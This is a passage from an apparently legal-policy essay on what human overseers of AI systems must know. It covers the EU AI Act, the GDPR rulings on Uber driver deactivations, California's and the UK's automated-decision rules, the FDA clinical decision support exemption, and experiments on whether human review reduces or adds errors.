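The exemption for older systems is generous. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of the CV program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private employer using that program would not have to assign a competent overseer under Article 26. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside the program would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether a routine update by the model's supplier would, although such an update can alter the scores.

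Under the Digital Omnibus, Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, in which case parts of Articles 13 and 14 may not apply.

As of summer 2026, the Commission had still not issued the official guidance that would clarify what "properly" means. It has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include everything discussed here. The amendments added Article 26 to that list but set no deadline. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the drafts that accompanied the Omnibus instead covered which systems are high-risk and the separate transparency duties of Article 50.

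The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies for standards that cover human oversight. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council said the standards were still late, and gave this as a reason for the postponement. Without a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what an overseer should be able to understand, and later defend its answer to a regulator.

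### Instructions for a CV-screening program

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of hiring software. One question is whether the instructions cover the limitations of the test data, and another is which tools help a recruiter interpret a score. The questions prompt providers to collect evidence but do not specify what counts as a good answer.

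A good answer would start with the errors the recruiter's program makes for each group of applicants. In an example with invented figures, the provider takes 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters judged qualified and counts how many the program leaves off the shortlist.

| Qualified applicants | Number in the test | Wrongly left off | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree from the country of the job | 800 | 64 | 8% |
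| With a degree from abroad | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 108 | 11% |

A provider that printed only the bottom row would give an accurate figure but hide the most useful fact. Article 13 requires figures by group only "when appropriate", but it is hard to see why they would be inappropriate in hiring, where unequal treatment is the main danger. The provider would also struggle to argue that it may not collect sensitive data such as ethnicity, because the 2026 amendments allow providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough, and they delete the data afterwards.

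The recruiter can use these numbers to decide which rejected CVs to read. Say 300 people apply, 40 of them with foreign degrees. The program leaves 30 of those 40 off the shortlist, along with 200 of the others. If a fifth of each group is qualified, it has probably missed about two qualified people with foreign degrees and about four others. Reading the 30 rejected CVs with foreign degrees should turn up one good applicant in every 15 or so, while reading the other 200 would turn up one in about 50. If she has only an hour, she should start with the foreign degrees.

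She should not rely too heavily on the table. The provider measured errors against the judgement of earlier recruiters, and if they also undervalued foreign degrees, the true error rate for applicants with those degrees is higher than 22 per cent. The test may also have included only six people with degrees from one country, too few to give a meaningful rate.

The instructions would also have to describe the conditions in which the program fails, preferably with something to do about each:

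- The program may lose text from CVs with columns or images. The recruiter should open the original whenever the extracted summary looks thin.
- The provider has tested it in English, French and German only. She should read CVs in other languages herself.
- It lowers the score for career breaks, even when the job does not call for unbroken experience. She can look for breaks among applicants just below the cut-off.
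- The error rates hold for one version of the language model. After an update, she should treat them as out of date until the provider has repeated the tests.

The recruiter could learn all of this in a morning. None of it requires knowing how the model works internally, and neither does most of what she needs to interpret a particular score. If the program can show that an applicant's score would rise from 41 to 63 without a two-year career gap, the recruiter can decide that the gap is irrelevant and override the score.

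The law requires the language model's developer to give companies that build on the model only a high-level description of it and its data. The fuller technical documentation goes to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues argue that this lack of information makes it difficult for the program's maker to prove compliance, and in turn for the employer to oversee the system.

This makes it much harder to explain why the program makes an error, and somewhat harder to find out how often it does. Without any help from the model's developer, the program's maker can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or remove one item at a time and see how the score changes. But it can't anticipate unannounced updates or test for failures that nobody has thought of. The Act addresses this by requiring a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and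 technical access that the program's maker needs. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching that duty, which strengthens the position of small software firms in dealing with large model developers.

An employer might paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the specialised program. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Articles 13 and 14. The chatbot's developer would then have to tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of use could be enough to specify this, and the employer would then have to discover the limitations alone.

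Even excellent instructions don't fix a weakness in how the program divides the work. Punzi and colleagues describe a process in which the software ranks the applicants and a human makes the final decision. For applicants on the shortlist, the recruiter is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nobody gets the job without her approval. For the 230 people below the cut-off, she is at most a switch, because their rejections go through unless she opens a file, and nothing on her screen prompts her to do so. The error rates in the instructions are mostly about those 230 people. An employer that wanted her to use those rates would have to give her access to the rejected CVs and time to read some.

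## Dismissed drivers and California's rules: what a human reviewer must know

Under the AI Act, a company can face a fine if the recruiter overseeing its hiring software is not competent. The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a decision as made by the machine if the person who signs it contributes too little, though it does not forbid ignorant reviewers.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

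The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection regulators wrote jointly, do not let a company escape all this by paying somebody to press a button. Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have "the authority and competence to change the decision". In English, "competence" could mean only legal power, but Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings discussed below, paraphrases "authority" and "competence" as "bevoegd" (authorised) and "bekwaam" (able). The regulators did not specify how able the reviewer has to be.

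### Four Uber drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's staff had met this standard. Uber had told four drivers that it had permanently closed their accounts for fraud, and had given three of them no details, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and a risk team in Kraków investigated each alert. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond those the software supplied, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court had accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

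Uber had not explained to the appeal court how its employees influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding. Uber had also not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that their reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22.

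Driver 3 lost because Uber had held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough.

Courts rarely ask what a reviewer knows, so the remark about qualifications matters, but it should not carry too much weight. The court did not test any employee's competence. It decided against Uber because the evidence lacked several things, including proof of what the employees knew. Driver 3's case suggests that this gap was not decisive, because the court apparently accepted the interview without separate proof that the interviewer understood the fraud software. An interview shows that someone sought information the software lacked, but not that they knew how to interpret it.

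The classification mattered because the court held that people have a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is solely automated. According to Metikoš, Uber had to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had considered and their weight "at an aggregate level". Driver 3 had no such right to an explanation. Uber argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court found that secrecy could not justify withholding everything. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions, records that a court found in October that Uber had not complied. The penalty payments came to €584,000.

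A much larger case against Uber adds little about what reviewers must know. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating accounts between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from French drivers. Uber blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, says the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations, so there was no reviewer whose competence it could assess. Uber has appealed, and it told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

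### California's test of human involvement

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology specify, in a definition, what a human reviewer must know. The board of the state's privacy agency approved them on 24 July 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

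The regulations apply to technology that works on personal information if its computations take the place of human decision-making, wholly or in large part. They do so when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* sets out what a person must do to count as involved:

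- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The reviewer must meet all three requirements. If a landlord's employee has full power to overrule a tenant-screening score but does not know whether a high score is good or bad, the landlord is using automated decision-making technology under the rules. The landlord must then notify applicants beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how it used the technology. If the employee knows how to interpret the score and meets the other two requirements, the landlord has none of these duties.

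California's requirement that a reviewer "know" how to interpret and use the system's output is unusual. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that the system enable overseers to interpret its output. Lawyers have already begun to describe the California requirement less strictly. Ogletree Deakins, which advises employers, says that businesses must ensure reviewers are "trained" to interpret and use the output. Under California's regulations, an employee who took the training but did not learn how to do this would not count as a human reviewer.

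The regulations require only modest knowledge of the reviewer. They do not separately mention the technology's limitations, and a reviewer can know how to interpret a score, meaning what it measures and whether a high score is good or bad, without knowing that it is unreliable for people who have recently moved. A strict regulator could argue that a reviewer who doesn't know when to distrust an output doesn't know how to "use" it. That seems the better reading, but a business could reasonably dispute it.

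An earlier draft of the definition also covered scores that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision, so the reviewer's knowledge would have mattered less. One public comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency objected that this would regulate human decisions merely because technology had informed them. The final definition does not include such scores.

The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite approach in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. It held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under this ruling, a score that a bank officer follows nearly every time would still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if she understands it perfectly. Citing the ruling, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company can comply with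 the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

### The British version

Britain still distinguishes solely automated decisions from those with human involvement, but it has loosened the restrictions on the former. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, though tighter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act does not specify what a reviewer has to know, but ministers may define "meaningful" in secondary legislation, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*.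 For now the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's draft guidance of March 2026, which goes well beyond California's test by requiring reviewers to understand a system's limitations and risks. The regulator's impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

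### What a company loses when its reviewer knows too little

| Law | What the reviewer needs | If the reviewer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the person has a right to information about its logic |
| California | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output, analysis, authority | The business owes notice, access to information and usually an opt-out |
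| UK, since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement; the draft guidance adds understanding of the system | The decision is generally lawful, but the person can get information, respond, contest it and ask for a human |

These laws require a knowledgeable reviewer only if a company wants an exemption, much as American law does for some medical software. A company that cannot find anyone able to assess its software can still comply by admitting that the decisions are automated and accepting the consequences. Similarly, a state can always comply with the proposed ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects by not using them.

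But the consequences differ a lot. An EU company without an exception has to stop, so it has a strong reason to train its reviewers or pretend it has trained them. A Californian business might find it cheaper to dismiss the reviewers and send out notices. Applicants could be better off with that than with a reviewer who barely passes the test, because they would at least learn about the software and could often opt out.

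Unfortunately, as Driver 3's case shows, people lose rights when the reviewer's involvement is judged sufficient, even if the decision still rested mostly on the software. Metikoš points out that they may need an explanation just as much as people subject to fully automated decisions. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. This approach would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate what reviewers do. It would also give reviewers more information, since a company that must be able to explain its software to a driver can explain it to its own staff.

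If a decision counts as automated because the reviewer did not understand the output, the remedy may be another reviewer, who has to understand it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of them explicitly let people request a human review afterwards. The Dutch Data Protection Authority considers its advice on meaningful intervention relevant to these later reviews too.

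### Proving what a reviewer knew

Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. It is presumably no easier to prove what that human knew. In the Uber case, this difficulty worked against the company, because the court expected Uber to substantiate its account of what happened in Kraków. That seems right, because a dismissed driver cannot find out who looked at the file.

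Uber's protocols were weak evidence because they described what employees were supposed to do. Figures on how often reviewers disagree with the software are better evidence, but they can mislead. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. If the reviewers clear only two drivers, they have caught at most two of the 100 mistakes, and a court could fairly call their work symbolic. A team that cleared 100 drivers at random would look much more independent, but it would clear about 90 fraudsters and only about 10 innocent drivers, and about 90 innocent drivers would still lose their accounts.

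A company could test its reviewers with planted errors, like those on the EDPS's checklist, taken from closed cases in which its software turned out to be wrong. This would distinguish knowledge from mere willingness to disagree with the software. Together with reasons written at the time of each decision, the results would be fairly strong evidence of what a reviewer knows. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, points out that the guidelines already tell companies to record how far a human takes part and at what stage. Those records could also include what the reviewers got right.

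### A reviewer who knows the protocol but cannot assess the output

Suppose the software flags a driver because his phone was twice recorded three kilometres from where he ended a trip. The reviewer knows that the protocol treats two such mismatches in a month as confirmed fraud. She applies this rule correctly, and a colleague agrees, but she does not know that phones often report the wrong location near tall buildings.

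The reviewer passes a literal reading of California's knowledge test, because she knows what the flag means and how the company wants her to use it. But she should fail the analysis test, because she only applied a second rule to the output of the first, which a computer could have done. A colleague's confirmation does not help if he has read the same protocol.

She could phone the driver. If he says that both trips ended beside office towers, she can check a map and assess the flag without learning anything about the software. This is probably the best justification for the weight the Amsterdam court gave to an interview. The Dutch authority gives a similar example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the worker had been at the dentist.

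A conversation helps much less when the output is only a score from a trained model. If the screen shows just "fraud risk 0.93", the driver does not know what to deny and the reviewer does not know what to ask. The reviewer may also defer to the number. The Dutch authority describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership but starts to doubt this after seeing that an algorithm gave the applicant's letter a 9. The interviewer's judgement is based on experience and is harder to defend than a figure.

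Such a reviewer might still decide well by ignoring the score and investigating from scratch, but then there is little reason to buy the software. If she relies on the score, her employer has trouble justifying the decision, even if a human formally makes it. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) cites a 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court that quotes official advice on self-learning systems. According to that advice, the human user does not understand why such a system has found a link, and a public body that bases its actions even partly on the system cannot properly justify them.

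## American medical software law: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

A reviewer who sees only "fraud risk 0.93" cannot check the score, and data protection law may require her employer to treat the decision as automated. Under American law, medical software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations. Otherwise, its maker generally has to convince a regulator that it works.

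### The four conditions of the exemption

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act removed some software from the legal definition of a "device", which put it beyond the usual reach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that reviews medical devices. Software that supports clinical decisions has to meet four conditions, which now stand in the U.S. Code:

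- Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
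- It enables that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to "rely primarily" on any of them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The last condition sets out what a doctor has to understand, and each part of it narrows that requirement. It refers to the "basis" of a recommendation, so it is mainly about the particular output. The word "primarily" lets the doctor give the software some weight. "Enabling" and "intent" make the test depend on what the maker built and why, so the maker is not in breach if a doctor never looks at the reasons. The same is true under Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

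The person reading the recommendation must also be a health professional, which includes nurses and pharmacists. A program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients to use themselves therefore counts as a device, even if it explains its calculations well. The law in effect presumes that licensed professionals know enough to judge a recommendation, and it doesn't require doctors to be tested on the software.

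### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

Congress did not specify what a doctor has to see, so the detail comes from non-binding FDA guidance. The agency's 2022 version was much narrower than its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. FDA (2022) reasoned that a doctor who gets a single answer is more likely to accept it than one who gets a list. It therefore treated software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a disease, as directing the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it.

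Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that conditions like these had no clear basis in the statute, as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) recounts. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is a version from 29 January with minor corrections.

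| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Identify them, with their relevance, how to obtain them and the quality required | Same |
| Logic | Summarise "the logic or methods" | Summarise "the general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| Data | Describe them so that the doctor can judge whether they represent her patients | Same |
| Validation | Describe the results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or highly variable performance | Same |
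| A single recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still outside the exemption, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth; in many of the FDA's examples, also the third |

In both versions the software should also point out missing or corrupted data about the patient in front of the doctor.

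In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say the 2022 disclosures were virtually impossible to make, especially for companies with complex or secret algorithms, and they welcome the lighter wording. The risk is that a maker could write only "machine learning" under "general approach". But the FDA also added that the description must be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

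One of the FDA's examples shows roughly how that applies to a trained model. A program reads patients' records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses the program's purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. The program is still a device, because the doctor cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the maker kept the validation data separate from the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

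A maker that supplied all of this might well qualify, since the FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches. But this information would not give a doctor a mechanistic understanding of the model. The doctor could know that age and breast density carried the most weight without knowing how the model combined them. Evans and Ossorio had already asked, in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), whether such software can explain its recommendations in terms a doctor can understand.

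Disclosure doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA regards software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition, and notes that people defer to machines more when they are in a hurry. A program that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can be exempt, but one that uses symptoms and a blood level to judge whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning, and recommends the antidote, is a device. A program that predicts heart attacks over the next 24 hours needs review and one that predicts "future" heart attacks may not, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not give a cut-off.

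### A dosing tool and an ECG network

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. A dosing tool takes the patient's age, weight and latest blood creatinine result, which indicates how well the kidneys are working. It offers two options, a smaller dose at the usual interval or the usual dose less often. Below them, it shows the inputs, the date of the blood test, the guideline and its edition, and the row of the guideline's table that it applied.

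This tool can be exempt because a single laboratory result counts as medical information rather than a signal, the tool gives options to a professional, and she can check them against the guideline. If the blood test is five days old and the patient has become much sicker since, she can see that the dose may be wrong and order another test. She needs to know very little about how often the tool makes mistakes, because she can check the recommendation for her patient.

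If the tool recommended one dose instead of two, it would fall outside the exemption, though the FDA would probably choose not to regulate it if no other dose made sense. If it were meant to choose doses for patients in septic shock, it would be a device, because the doctor would have minutes at most to decide.

A neural network can analyse an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimate the likelihood that the heart is pumping too little blood with each beat. Doctors normally diagnose this with an ultrasound scan. A cardiologist looking at the same ECG may not see what the network responded to.

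Machine-learning products of this kind are in use. RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II* lists several that the FDA cleared in 2025, including one from Anumana. RegDataLab's *SHP — Cardiac Amyloidosis Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II* reports that the FDA cleared another Anumana product in April 2026, which checks for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart.

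The ECG network is a device because it analyses a signal, and it would be one even if a doctor could follow every step. The FDA regulates software that only measures heart rate from an ECG for the same reason. The network would also fail the fourth condition, because the FDA expects a recommendation to rest on information whose meaning the doctor can understand independently, and here she cannot read the feature that matters.

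Its maker therefore needs evidence. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices into classes by the controls needed to provide "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness" of each device. These ECG products are in class II, which requires special controls for the type of device in addition to the general ones. They reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such evidence can show that the network finds the disease about as well as intended, but it does not have to show that patients live longer as a result.

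When a device's performance has been tested, a doctor doesn't need to understand why its network flagged a patient, but she still needs a functional understanding of its limits. Viz HCM, for example, looks in adults' ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380 — Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*, it is not for patients with pacemakers, and a doctor should not use it to rule out the disease or replace a full evaluation. If she takes a negative result as an all-clear, she has misused the device, however accurate it is.

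### Comprehension or evidence

The maker of software that works from medical records can choose between these two routes. The FDA describes two programs that rank approved drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full studies and identifies those that best match her patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Nothing in the description suggests it is less accurate. Its maker could publish the missing information and avoid review, or keep it private and submit evidence.

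American device law thus allows incomprehensible programs but regulates them. It is probably more lenient than the Red Cross's formula for autonomous weapons, since it accepts unexplained errors if tests show they are rare enough for the intended use. Other fields could copy this approach only if they had a comparable way of testing.

Software that analyses images or signals is a device no matter what its maker discloses. Under the U.S. Code, the government can also bring exempt decision software back under regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must consider, among other things, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. Before regulating the software, it must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

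### Doctors who do not read the reasons

The exemption protects patients only to the extent that doctors check the tool's recommendations. Suppose the dosing tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and a programming mistake makes 100 of them wrong. If doctors compare one in 20 recommendations with the guideline, chosen roughly at random, they will catch about five of the errors. A pharmacist may catch some of the other 95, but the FDA has never tested the tool. Researchers have studied whether explanations improve decisions, but a maker does not have to show that its own explanations do. The FDA only suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information.

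This is a serious weakness, though less so for the dosing tool than one would think from the numbers. One doctor who notices that the dose doesn't match the guideline can report it, and the correction protects other doctors' patients too. No doctor could find an error in the ECG network that way. The FDA's advice to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader also makes it more likely that someone will check.

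The objection is stronger against risk scores. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 14 per cent risk of a heart attack can see that the program used his weight, smoking and blood pressure, but she cannot work out from them whether the figure should have been 14 or 24. She can also review the studies, but she depends on validation that no regulator has examined for the number itself. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA used to be too strict with low-risk software, also worry about scores without proper validation. The 2026 revision may have gone too far here, since it relies on the doctor's understanding even though she cannot really check the answer.

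### Conditions that change after the tests

Evidence of performance comes from test conditions, and results may differ elsewhere. Suppose a neural network that reads ECGs flags 90 per cent of patients with a weak heart and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. In a heart clinic where a fifth of patients have the condition, about 69 per cent of those it flags have it. In general practices where 2 per cent of patients have it, the figure is about 16 per cent, even though the network's error rates are the same. A doctor can allow for this difference if the instructions explain it.

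She cannot allow for a change that nobody has noticed. If the practices buy new ECG machines that filter the signal differently, the network might find only 60 per cent of the patients with a weak heart. Among 10,000 patients, it would then miss 80 of the 200 who have the condition, up from 20. Doctors would have little reason to scan those 80, and scanning 200 unflagged patients at random would find fewer than two of them on average. It would be more useful to track the share of flagged patients whose ultrasound confirms the disease, which would fall from about 16 to 11 per cent, but somebody would have to collect and review those results.

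Regulators have dealt more fully with changes to the software than with changes in the setting where it is used. In June 2026 the FDA placed a type of machine-learning imaging software with a "predetermined change control plan" in class II, according to the Federal Register (2026). In such a plan, the maker describes future modifications and how it will test them. This helps with an update to the network, but it doesn't cover the new ECG machines.

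Generative AI, which can answer almost any question a doctor types, makes both routes harder. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. The month before, the FDA had published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering competence tests modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The agency might also accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards, through repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sample output.

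Monitoring is the right response to drift, but not every test would detect it. Repeating a benchmark on stored ECGs would miss the problem with the new machines, because the stored recordings came from the old ones. Clinicians reviewing a sample would also miss it unless they had the ultrasound results.

Health care provider organisations told the FDA in October that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The organisations are probably right about testing before release. After release, however, the hospital has the ultrasound results, and the maker will learn that its network is missing patients only if the hospital shares those results.

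## Experiments on whether overseers can learn and use a system's limits

Some laws rely on people knowing a system's limits, such as an ECG network's tendency to miss patients or the kinds of CVs a recruiting program misreads. These laws assume that people who know the limits will catch more of the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, usually by giving people a task, an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and varying amounts of information about the adviser.

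### How an overseer can add more errors than she removes

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of those errors (60 per cent). She also distrusts 38 of the 950 correct outputs (4 per cent) and replaces them with wrong ones. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 58, even though she corrected most of the system's mistakes.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

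*e × d > (1 − e) × f*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. In the example, the left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.038. With an error rate of 5 per cent, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. With an error rate of 1 per cent, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who overrides at random is equally likely to do either, and so makes any system worse if it is right more than half the time.

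The table shows what happens if the same overseer, with the same 60 per cent and 4 per cent, works with better and better systems.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without her | Errors per 1,000 with her | False-override rate she must stay below to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 76 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 44 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 40 | 0.06% |

She breaks even at an error rate of 6.25 per cent. Her detection rate would probably also fall as the system improved, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

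The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the system's mistakes are rejections of good applicants and the overseer's are unnecessary interviews, her oversight may be well worth having. In the first example, she does more good than harm if a mistake by the system is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as one of hers. The formula also assumes that when she changes a wrong output, her answer is right, which is guaranteed only when there are just two possible answers.

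Real overseers can be much worse than the one in the example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that drew on several types of data and was right in 75 per cent of cases. Participants who saw only its overall advice overrode 44 per cent of its wrong answers and 32 per cent of its correct ones. In 1,000 cases, they would make about 382 errors, compared with 250 if they accepted all the AI's advice. Other participants also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations. They overrode 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 23 per cent of the correct ones, which would lead to about 331 errors, still more than if they had accepted all the advice. The added information reduced errors only because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

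### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of older work, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

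The average combines opposite results. In experiments where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. They identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The difference is probably because people who know a subject well also know when to doubt advice about it.

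Results varied a lot between experiments, and most used tasks that researchers had designed for the study. Still, in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, roughly as an approver does. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so it presumably outperforms the person more often now than it did in this sample.

Whether these results are encouraging for oversight depends on the comparison. A doctor who has to make the diagnosis anyway wants to know if AI improves on her unaided work. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, they gain from any AI that is right more than about a quarter of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold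 is about 42 per cent. But a legislator who puts a person in charge of catching an AI's mistakes needs to know if the person improves on the AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count oversight as effective if it reduces harm, whether people take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to outperform either alone. They consider the conditions for achieving this still poorly understood.

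Some ways of combining people and AI produce better results than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining doctors' and AI models' diagnoses were the most accurate across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. They did better because people and models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Pooling answers like this does not require any doctor to judge whether the AI is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* says that accuracy has also improved in certain tasks when the system proposes a small set of answers and a person chooses among them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites evaluations of three tools for supervising AI agents, in which agents working with a person outperformed agents working alone. In that setting, people can contribute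 their own preferences and knowledge of the situation as well as spot errors.

### Telling people how often a system is wrong

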